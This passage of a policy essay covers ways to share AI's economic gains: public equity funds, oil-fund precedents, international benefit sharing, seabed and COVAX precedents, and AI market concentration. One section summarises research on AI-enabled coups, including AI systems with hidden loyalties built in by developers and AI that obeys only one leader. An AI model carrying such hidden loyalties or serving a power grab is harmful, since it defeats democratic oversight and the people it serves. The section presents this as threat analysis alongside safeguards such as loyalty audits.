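As of early December 2026, Sanders's bill has not become law, and no leading AI developer is publicly known to have given the federal government a stake under the voluntary plan. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. It would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The public may support the idea more than Congress does. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which 69% favoured making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund.

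### Alaska and Norway

Supporters of public ownership often point to oil. Alaska set up its Permanent Fund 50 years ago with part of the state's oil revenue, and the fund now has more than $89 billion. It pays residents, including children, a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

Politics explains part of that variation. Alaska has a formula for the dividend, but since 2016 its leaders have often paid less than the formula gives. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend must compete with other public spending for money each year. Residents therefore own the fund in name but cannot demand payment from it. Americans would be in much the same position under Sanders's bill.

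Norway's fund also gets its money from petroleum, but it does not send cheques to citizens. The government spends part of the returns on public services, so Trammell and Ho consider it closer to universal basic services. Norwegians get more from the fund if they use more health care or education, while every Alaskan who qualifies gets the same amount. Both funds show that a government can save a large windfall for decades instead of spending it at once.

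AI differs from oil in two important ways. Alaska and Norway already owned their oil, so they could charge companies for extracting it without taking anyone's property. Oil also can't move to another country when taxes rise, but AI engineers can, and developers can build their next data centre elsewhere. Sanders's bill would treat some companies that moved abroad as American for tax purposes if their owners or managers stayed largely the same, but it could not stop people from founding new companies abroad.

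Oil also stays in the ground if nobody drills for it. AI chips lose their value within years, and a model may be obsolete within months, so today's AI wealth depends on constant new investment. AI's closest equivalents to oil are scarce sites with grid connections, and perhaps unique datasets that the government controls. A public charge for using these would resemble an oil royalty much more than a 50% stake in every robot maker would.

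The funds also invest differently. Norway uses its petroleum revenue to buy shares in thousands of companies around the world, so it depends less and less on one industry, while Sanders's fund would put all its money into AI. That would be reckless for an ordinary pension fund, but Korinek and Lockwood see public shares in AI as insurance, because they should be worth most if AI takes over much of the economy and tax revenue from wages falls. If AI disappoints, the shares do badly, but people keep their jobs.

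### Whether the government may take the shares

The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026) describes Sanders's plan as seizing property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Taxes are not normally takings, but a tax that companies must pay in their own shares looks unusually like one. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop.

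Defenders can reply that the companies would issue new shares, so nobody would have to surrender existing ones. A judge might accept that, even though current shareholders' stakes in the companies would be halved. The bill also calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity, which may help it avoid a rule that Congress must divide direct taxes among the states by population. If the courts nevertheless required full compensation, the government would have to pay about $7 trillion, the full value of the shares it received.

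Most of this problem is avoided if companies give the government a stake voluntarily or in exchange for something. The government got its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for subsidies. It could also ask for shares in return for land, grid connections or public research, provided that companies were really free to refuse.

### Whether investors would stay away

A sudden tax on existing capital does not discourage the investment that created it, since that investment has already been made. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that such a tax is better in theory than taxing the normal return every year. But they think that in practice investors would fear the government would do it again.

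Under Sanders's bill, an AI start-up with sales of $199 million would owe nothing, but one with sales a little over $200 million would owe the government half of its shares. After that, every time the company issued shares to new investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

Suppose the government owns half of a company worth $100 billion and keeps a half share when the company raises $10 billion by selling new shares at a fair price. If the company invests the money in something worth exactly $10 billion, it is then worth $110 billion, and the government's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. They would gain only if the investment was worth more than twice what it cost. The company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits,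 but a company that is losing money has no profits to reinvest.

A government could buy the shares with tax revenue instead. A 5% stake in $14 trillion worth of companies would cost $700 billion, or about 2% of annual US GDP. Buying shares this way would not deter investors. But the public would pay full price, and it would gain only if AI companies did better than investors expected. The public would be insured against being left out of future gains, but it would receive none of the wealth that AI has already created.

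### Who would control the companies

The American Action Forum fears that politicians would use public shares to pursue their own agendas, and that AI companies would choose suppliers for their White House connections. The commission's independence would depend partly on who held office. Four of its seven members would come from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House, so a party that held both chambers and the presidency could choose all seven. No more than four could belong to one party, but the other three could be sympathetic independents. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

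Supporters value public ownership partly because it gives the public control. The LPE Project argues that the public should have a say in decisions this important, and *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes for their civic benefits as well as the money. A fund meant only to make money could hold non-voting shares, or limit its votes as Norway's fund does, which generally may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company. But a passive fund would do little to address the worry that people whose labour isn't valuable would have no power.

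The American Action Forum also objects that one owner would hold half of every competing AI company. If one company cut its prices to win customers from another, the fund would lose money on both. The bill would forbid the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the commission's directors had the same goals. The danger is serious because most of the gains from past technology reached people through lower prices. If competition weakened, Americans could easily lose more to higher prices than they received in dividends.

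### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial interest in its own regulatory decisions. If delaying a risky model would reduce the developer's value by $20 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $1 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $10 billion. Tom's Hardware reported OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake days after the government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

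The federal government already faces this conflict to some extent, because it taxes company profits at 21% and so loses revenue when a profitable company earns less. But many more voters would notice a smaller annual cheque than a small fall in tax receipts, and they might blame the regulator who had delayed the model.

Sanders's bill would protect the fund's money by barring it from rescuing failing AI companies. Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if every American were a part-owner. But public ownership could also make companies more careful. The commission would have half the votes and public safety as one of its official goals, so it could vote to hold back a dangerous model that no regulator had the legal power to stop.

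## The case for sharing across borders

Senator Sanders's fund would pay about 345 million Americans, or 4% of humanity. Most plans to tax or part-own AI companies would likewise benefit only one country. A government can tax only the companies, owners and sales within its reach, and its voters expect it to spend the money on them. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

Nayebi, whose calculation covers the United States, warns that hosting or taxing an AI company does not give a country the only legitimate claim to its profits. A single model may depend on data labellers in Kenya, copper miners in Chile, writers in dozens of languages and paying users nearly everywhere.

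Some of Nayebi's suggested remedies would change who can tax the profits. A customer's country could withhold a tax from each payment to a foreign AI company, although the company might respond by raising its prices there. Governments could instead agree to divide a company's worldwide taxable profits by a formula, such as each country's share of its sales. If the company made a profit of $100 billion and the tax rate was 20%, a country with 2% of the sales would collect $400 million, while a poor country with 0.01% would collect only $2 million. Such a formula would do much more for India than for Malawi, so helping the poorest countries requires sharing on some basis other than what they buy.

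*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits.

### What there is to share

| Benefit | Example | What recipients still need | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
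| Money | Cash payments, or dividends from AI shares | Very little | Not once they have it |
| Computing power | Free time in a foreign data centre | Engineers and data | Yes, but chips shipped abroad are hard to recover |
| Access to models | Cheap subscriptions, or an open-weight model | Electricity, a device and usually internet access | Yes, unless they have the model's weights |
| Technical knowledge | Training for engineers | Computing power and data | No |
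| A say in decisions | A vote on safety standards | Experts of their own | Depends on the agreement |

Money is the most flexible way to share the gains, since a country can spend it on AI, malaria nets or roads. Suppose AI added about $10 trillion a year to the American economy, making it a third larger, and the government gave 0.7% of the increase to the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty. Each person would get about $100 a year, which is a lot for someone living on $2 a day. But 0.7% of national income is the United Nations' long-standing target for foreign aid, and only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded it in 2023. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025.

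Computing power is expensive, and a few countries control most of it. Training one large language model could cost $300 million to $400 million, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). The paper recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, and asks development banks to help pay for access. It also recommends open standards that would let users move their work elsewhere if a provider cut them off. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory named after the European particle physics centre. Businesses in every member country could use the laboratory's models over the internet, and licensed organisations could adapt them for particular uses.

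Computing power is of little use without people who know how to use it. In *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, Frazier asks whether sending a lot of computing power to Uruguay would make engineers suddenly appear there. Training engineers first may not work either, because they can leave. By one estimate from 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there.

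Access to models may be the easiest thing to share, since free versions exist and the price of a given level of performance is falling fast. A $20 monthly subscription, though, costs $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. For many people, being offline is a bigger obstacle. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and one study found that in sub-Saharan Africa 47% of city dwellers were online, compared with 12% of people in rural areas. Dennis and colleagues recommend paying for digital infrastructure now, since cables and phone masts carry few risks and are useful whatever happens to AI.

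Few poor countries have much say over AI. The United Nations examined seven recent international initiatives on governing AI. The G7, a group of rich democracies with 9% of the world's population, took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none.

### Why a leading country might share

Some people want to share AI's benefits because they think everyone has a moral claim to them, or because poor countries have the most to gain. Others want countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. A government that cares only about its own citizens might still share the benefits to get something in return.

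For example, it may want other countries to adopt safety rules. A country with no AI industry has little reason to pay for enforcing them, and a country that hopes to build an industry may fear that the rules will hold it back. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop advanced models and distribute them. Countries could join if they agreed to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use, much as the nuclear powers once offered civilian reactors to countries that would forgo nuclear weapons.

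Fairness and bargaining lead to very different payments. If the gains are shared because everyone bears the risks of AI, someone in Malawi should get as much as someone in Taiwan. In a bargain, Taiwan gets far more because it makes the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes one treaty, the Nagoya Protocol, as roughly a payment for genetic resources, and a country with nothing to sell gets little from such a deal.

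Sharing could also persuade rivals not to race. Suppose a country that is behind thinks it could spend $1 trillion on AI for a 20% chance of winning a prize worth $10 trillion. Racing would then gain it $1 trillion on average, after costs. If the leader promises it $1.5 trillion to stay out, it should accept if it thinks the chance of being paid is more than two-thirds. If the leader instead shares technology that raises the country's chance of winning to 40%, the average gain from racing rises to $3 trillion, which gives the country more reason to race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition that show a similar risk. Payments for staying out might also tempt other countries to start AI programmes just to be paid to stop.

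Governments also share technology to win customers and allies. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its basic principles, and the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI skills and access in developing countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between these two countries strongly influences where AI's benefits go. A poor country may gain while both want its support, but it could lose the help when the rivalry ends or when it votes against a donor's wishes.

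### Benefits, power and credible promises

A country can share benefits without sharing power. If the United States let Kenyan hospitals use an American model over the internet, Kenyans might be healthier, but the United States could end their access at any time. If it gave Kenya a copy of the model's weights, or a veto over the release of new models, Kenya could act against American wishes. Money is usually a benefit, but a payment large enough to fund an army or a rival AI industry also gives the recipient power.

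Givers prefer benefits they can withdraw, because then they can punish a recipient that breaks the rules, while recipients prefer benefits that can't be taken away. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around promised benefits could be more vulnerable than before if those benefits stopped. A health service that had replaced its radiologists with a foreign model, for instance, would be in serious trouble if the model's owner cut it off.

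Governments often keep promises to each other because they will need each other later. A country that cheats on a trade deal, for example, faces tariffs and finds the next deal harder to get. These penalties matter less to a country that is pulling far ahead in AI. If it expects to make everything it needs at home and to defend itself against anyone, it loses very little by breaking its word. Other countries can foresee this, so they may refuse a deal today that both sides would like.

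The leader could deposit money with a neutral party and forfeit the money if it broke the agreement. A deposit of $500 billion would deter it from cheating to save $200 billion, but not to save $5 trillion. International inspectors could detect cheating, but somebody would still have to punish it. Or the two sides could proceed in small steps, with the follower pausing its AI programme but keeping it intact in case the leader cheats. This works only while the follower could still catch up.

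The leading country can make its promise to share more believable by giving other countries something it can't take back before it gets too far ahead. It could pay them cash early, or let them hold chips and model weights on their own soil. But sharing chips and weights also shares power, and it carries the greatest risk of misuse. The leader may not be able to reassure the countries behind it completely while keeping a decisive lead.

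### The common heritage of mankind

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, outside any country's waters. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that no country should be able to claim them. The UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" in 1970, according to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank.

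The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made sharing across borders a legal rule for seabed minerals beyond national jurisdiction. Its *Principles Governing the Area* give all rights in these minerals to mankind as a whole, with the International Seabed Authority acting on its behalf. The Authority must share the financial benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing countries.

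The Convention also gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted to mine had to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal value. The Authority then chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company had good reason to divide the area fairly, because it did not know which half it would keep. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The Convention capped seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

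The duty to transfer technology was especially controversial. Any company seeking a mining contract with the Authority would have to promise to license its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. A developing country that planned to mine a reserved area could invoke the same promise.

The United States voted against the Convention, and President Reagan refused to sign it. He objected to the technology rule, the production limits and the lack of a guaranteed American role in decisions. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. The treaty therefore did not cover many of the companies most likely to have the technology.

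Negotiators tried to win these governments over with the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). It cancelled the compulsory transfer of technology. Governments began to apply it on the day the Convention came into force, so the original duty never took effect. The Enterprise and developing countries would have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and if they failed, the Authority could only ask companies and their governments to cooperate. The Agreement also ended the duty to finance the Enterprise and removed the production limits.

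The voting rules also changed. The Authority's Council has 36 seats, including four for big consumers of the metals, four for the biggest investors in seabed mining and four for big exporters. Three of the four members in any of these groups can block an important decision, even if the other 33 countries support it. One consumer seat is open to the United States, as the country that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force in November 1994.

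The United States has never taken the seat. President Clinton's administration signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has not approved the treaty. By 2025, 169 states and the European Union had joined it, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025). In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. A company that mined under such a permit would have no contract with the Authority and would pay it no royalties.

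The Authority has paid humanity nothing from mining, because nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reported that the Council approved no mining at its March meeting and had still not settled how to share the benefits. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 11 March 2026* (2026) reported that delegates were discussing royalties and a share of the profits when companies transfer their mining rights. The Council met again in July, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records, 44 years after governments adopted the Convention.

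Two legal scholars, Jaeckel and van Doorn, argue in *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* that the International Seabed Authority can't lawfully approve mining until its members agree how to share the proceeds. In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked its staff to develop a proposal for a Common Heritage Fund. The proceeds may be small. A study in Greenpeace International's *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* found that current proposals would return almost nothing to developing countries. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned the study.

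Seabed mining has been delayed for reasons besides the sharing rules. It is expensive, mines on land have supplied the same metals, and many governments worry about damage to the ocean. Although the treaty has paid out no money, it has led its members to give up any right to claim the seabed for themselves.

Still, the precedent is discouraging for AI. Countries agreed on common ownership before anyone had started mining, whereas AI companies already own their models and sell access to them. Even with that advantage, compulsory technology transfer was dropped after countries that had the technology refused to accept it.

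### COVAX

COVAX delivered far more than the seabed treaty, but late. The World Health Organization and two vaccine organisations set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but didn't reach its first billion until January 2022 and had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers and got many of the early COVID-19 vaccine doses. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports to keep doses for its own people, even though COVAX had a contract and the money to pay.

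AI models are easier to share than vaccines because copying them costs almost nothing, but running the copies takes chips and electricity. In a shortage, a government could keep computing power at home, as India did with vaccines.

### What governments have agreed about AI

In 2024, the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions, one led by the United States and one by China, that encouraged countries to help each other benefit from AI. That September, its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which includes commitments to help developing countries build their AI skills and resources. They also agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggest as a place to discuss benefit sharing. None of these texts legally requires countries to provide money, chips or models.

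In February 2026, New Delhi hosted the fourth global AI summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, or less than 50 cents per resident.

Eighty-seven countries, including the United States, China and Russia, support the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), as do the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. They agreed that the promise of AI is best realised only when humanity shares its benefits. On access to AI resources, they "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they call voluntary and non-binding. They also describe three other initiatives as voluntary: a platform for spreading successful uses of AI, a collection of security tools and a network of scientific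 institutions.

| | Deep seabed, since 1994 | COVAX | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes | Mining companies with a contract | Suppliers under contract, and donor governments | Nobody |
| To whom | Mankind, through the Authority | Mainly 92 poorer economies | – |
| How much | Undecided | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | No amount |
| What triggers payment | Commercial mining | Production and delivery dates | – |
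| Who can change the terms | Member states | The parties to each contract; donors for their gifts | Each country for itself |
| Who can sue | The Authority and member states, but no ordinary citizen | The buyer over its contracts, but hardly anyone over gifts | Nobody |

A non-binding agreement can still be useful. China and the United States would probably not both have supported a binding one, and shared tools and training can help people even if they are provided voluntarily. But a finance minister in Malawi can't budget for help that isn't guaranteed.

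### Misuse, corruption and weaker incentives

A model that helps a laboratory in Nairobi design vaccines might also help someone design a biological weapon. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm from sharing could outweigh all the benefits, and that some kinds of technology are practically impossible to recall once released. They suggest offering online access, which lets the developer block dangerous requests, or sharing narrow tools for farming and health care. Giving cash instead carries much less of this risk. Safeguards that leave the giver in control appeal least to countries that want independence.

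Money is easier to steal than access to a free AI model. If an AI fund paid governments, officials might keep some of the money or spend it on their supporters. The fund could pay people directly, for example through their mobile phones, but Dennis and colleagues note that people may object to outsiders deciding who gets large sums within a country. Free access to a model mostly helps people who already have an internet connection and some education, so direct payments are probably the better protection for the poorest.

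Sharing could also weaken incentives. Investors will build less if other countries take a large part of their profits, though a levy on rents would do less harm than one on ordinary returns. Giving away computing power might slow research and delay medicines that poor countries also need. If a developer's computing power triples every year, giving away 1% of it sets the developer back by about three days, and giving away 10% by about five weeks. Some researchers would welcome a slower pace because it would leave more time for work on safety.

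Markets may make some sharing unnecessary. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2, without any treaty. But cheap access does not replace lost wages. Dennis and colleagues warn that AI could take away many poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. If a model answered the calls that a company now sends to Manila, its customers might pay less, but the call-centre workers would lose their income and the Philippines would lose the tax on it.

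## The case for preventing monopoly over the technology itself

Someone who lives on a dividend from AI depends on whoever pays it. Alaska's leaders have often paid residents a smaller dividend than the state's own formula gives, even though voters can remove them. A company or government with sole control of advanced AI would have much less to fear from cutting payments. Some people therefore care less about how to divide the money than about who controls the models, chips and data centres. They want many independent owners, so that anyone refused by one owner can go to another.

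Preventing monopoly doesn't depend on promises from the owners. In the United States, antitrust law restricts monopolies, mergers and agreements between competitors. The government can enforce it, and a business harmed by an illegal monopoly can sue for three times its losses. Losing a job to AI is not in itself grounds for such a suit, so the law protects customers and rivals better than it protects workers.

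### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies treat ordinary people well mainly out of self-interest. An educated worker earns more profit for an employer and pays more tax. Citizens can also vote a government out or revolt against it.

A government funded by oil has less reason to invest in its citizens. Its money comes from a few wells, so a better primary school adds almost nothing to its revenue, and it may build little more than the roads and ports it needs to export the oil. Its citizens stay poor, which makes it harder for them to demand anything. Economists call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly the "resource curse".

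Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, which they call the "intelligence curse". Once AI is cheaper and better than people at most jobs, employers stop hiring. Governments then get much of their revenue from AI companies, and they gain more by helping those companies build data centres than by educating children who will never earn a taxable wage. A government that taxed AI to pay a basic income might also fall behind rivals that reinvested the money. Drago and Laine think this curse would be stronger than the one from oil, because oil runs out and people still have to pump and guard it, whereas AI would keep improving and could replace soldiers and officials too.

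They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Natural resources supply about 30% of government revenue in Norway, about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

But Norway and the Congo have almost the same share, even though Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each resident and nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The Congo is also a poor example of the resource curse, because most of its mineral wealth is still in the ground and the World Bank blames its poverty on war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

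Norway already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. That is encouraging for the countries where most AI companies' customers live, though less so for China.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a fairer comparison. Between 1995 and 2014 both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The president's circle in Equatorial Guinea kept the oil money. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of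 revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could spot most plots early and fight rebels with drones.

No oil state fully tests their argument, because none has had a population whose labour was worth nothing. Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, so it has a financial reason to educate its people as well as a democratic one. The evidence from oil states suggests that good institutions can survive large oil revenues if they are already in place, but we can't infer from it whether they would survive the end of paid work.

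Breaking up a monopoly wouldn't end the intelligence curse either, since ten AI companies could have as little use for workers as one. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, and later AI that individual users control directly. They cite the shift from bronze to iron as a precedent. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power and wealth then became less concentrated.

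### How a few people could seize power

People who plan a coup usually need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him or her. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use, including in the military. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers. Forethought, the research organisation that published the work, says in a summary with the same title that the most likely plotters are heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officers, and warns that established democracies are vulnerable too.

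Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on what future systems might be able to do. Several of the proposed safeguards depend on having more than one developer. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their best systems with several outside groups, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent companies. If one company's model had a secret loyalty, the others could help detect or resist it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend rules against misuse and audits for hidden loyalties, which would be useful even with only one developer.

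### Where market power could arise

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the results. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a single firm scores 10,000. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to each layer of the AI industry, as of July 2026.

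| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Packaging, which joins processors to memory | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,400, from that share alone |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 |
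| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest firms together) | 1,410 |
| Use of leading models on one platform | 19% (largest developer) | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on models, the least concentrated layer. A high concentration score shows where customers have few alternatives. It does not prove that a firm is abusing its position, since the firm may just make the best product.

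The 86% for AI chips probably leaves out chips that companies design for their own use. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from its own chips. Those chips make up about 19% of the total, so no other designer could supply more than about 81%. Google's example also shows that a rich company can avoid depending on Nvidia, the leading chip maker, though few others could afford to.

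Control of a material can be dangerous even if its price hardly matters. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price makes the chip only 0.9% more expensive, but a factory that can't get gallium can't make the chip at all. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that China's dominance comes from its refineries, not its geology, so other countries could build refineries of their own.

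Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, some of it from companies that sell competing models. A supplier such as Google could therefore favour its own models when chips are scarce, although it would lose rental income by doing so.

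No developer had a decisive lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, while SpaceXAI, the fifth-largest developer it covers, used about 0.6 million. Most AI computing power probably went to other users, so newcomers could still rent some. Epoch AI warns that the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

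The models themselves look competitive. Akimitsu's 19% comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and about 66% of the activity there went to Chinese open-weight models. But those figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI serves about a billion users. Leading models also come mostly from two countries. American and Chinese organisations released 147 of the 164 in Akimitsu's 2025 sample.

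Distribution could therefore be a stronger source of power than the models. A company that already supplies someone's phone or office software can make its own assistant the default, and many people never change a default. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying phone and browser makers to make its search engine the default. The following year the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals, including for its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals.

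### Mergers and break-ups

Merger control can stop a company from buying its way to a monopoly. In 2022 Nvidia abandoned its plan to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, after American regulators sued. But companies can sometimes get what they want from another company without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid for a licence to its models. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger but let it stand. One drawback of strict merger control is that investors put less money into start-ups that they can't later sell to a large company.

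Merger rules don't help against a company that grows without buying others, and American law allows a monopoly won with a better product. Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated layers because they are in foreign or state hands. That is largely true of ASML and Chinese gallium, but not of Nvidia, which is American. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions a US Justice Department investigation into whether Nvidia has behaved as an illegal monopolist.

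A court could break up a company that violated the law, but having each successor duplicate its work might be expensive. Suppose the company spends $10 billion a year developing models, and a court splits it into five. If each successor spends as much as the original did, their customers must eventually cover $50 billion a year. If they divide the old budget, each has only $2 billion and may fall behind. The same paper cites a finding by the think tank RAND that the market for these models has some features of a natural monopoly, meaning a market that a single firm can supply most cheaply.

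Splitting a company between layers avoids that problem. If a cloud business had to separate from its model developer, nobody would have to train an extra model, and the cloud business would have less reason to favour one customer. The company might lose some efficiency, as Google would if its chip designers no longer worked with the people who train its models.

Antitrust law can also hinder safety work. Rival developers that want to test models together or agree to delay a dangerous release may worry that a court will treat this as collusion. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules on how developers may work together on safety standards. A narrow exemption for safety research would help if companies could not also use it to fix prices.

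### Making products work together

Interoperability rules require products from different companies to work together. The maker of an AI assistant might have to let users take their past conversations and saved instructions to a rival, or a phone maker might have to give every assistant the same access to the calendar and microphone. Customers could then switch more easily, so a company would have to serve them well to keep them.

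Each new connection is also another way for private data to leak. An assistant that can read someone's email and make payments is an attractive target for attackers, so a phone maker has good reason to check rivals' assistants before letting them in. But it also has a selfish reason to reject them, so an independent body could do the checking. Interoperability costs investors less than a break-up, but it doesn't help customers when all the available assistants run on the same scarce chips.

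### The Bell decree

A compulsory licence legally requires a patent holder to let others use an invention, free or for a set fee. Congress has allowed such licences on some nuclear patents, and American courts have used them against monopolies. The best-studied example involves the Bell System, the telephone group that AT&T headed.

In the 1950s the Bell System controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, Bell's parent company, and to split Western Electric into three. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against the breakup, and in 1956 the case ended in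 a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree left Bell intact but required it to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of every business except telecommunications. This made 7,820 patents available to license at no charge, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the country.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied whether other inventors then built more on Bell's work. Inventors still had to cite the Bell patents they used, even when they no longer had to pay for them, so the researchers counted citations from other companies. They compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations by 1949. They found matches for 4,533 Bell patents among 70,180 others. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954, when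 Bell offered to license its patents and the outcome became predictable. The researchers then estimated

citations = a + b₁ × Bell + b₂ × After + b₃ × (Bell × After)

for each patent and year from 1949 to 1960. "Bell" is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for any other, and "After" is 1 from 1955 onwards. The first three terms allow for any lasting difference between the groups and for the fact that all patents receive fewer citations as they age. They predict that a Bell patent would have received 0.183 − 0.004 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations a year without the decree. The effect of the decree, b₃, was 0.020, an increase of 17%.

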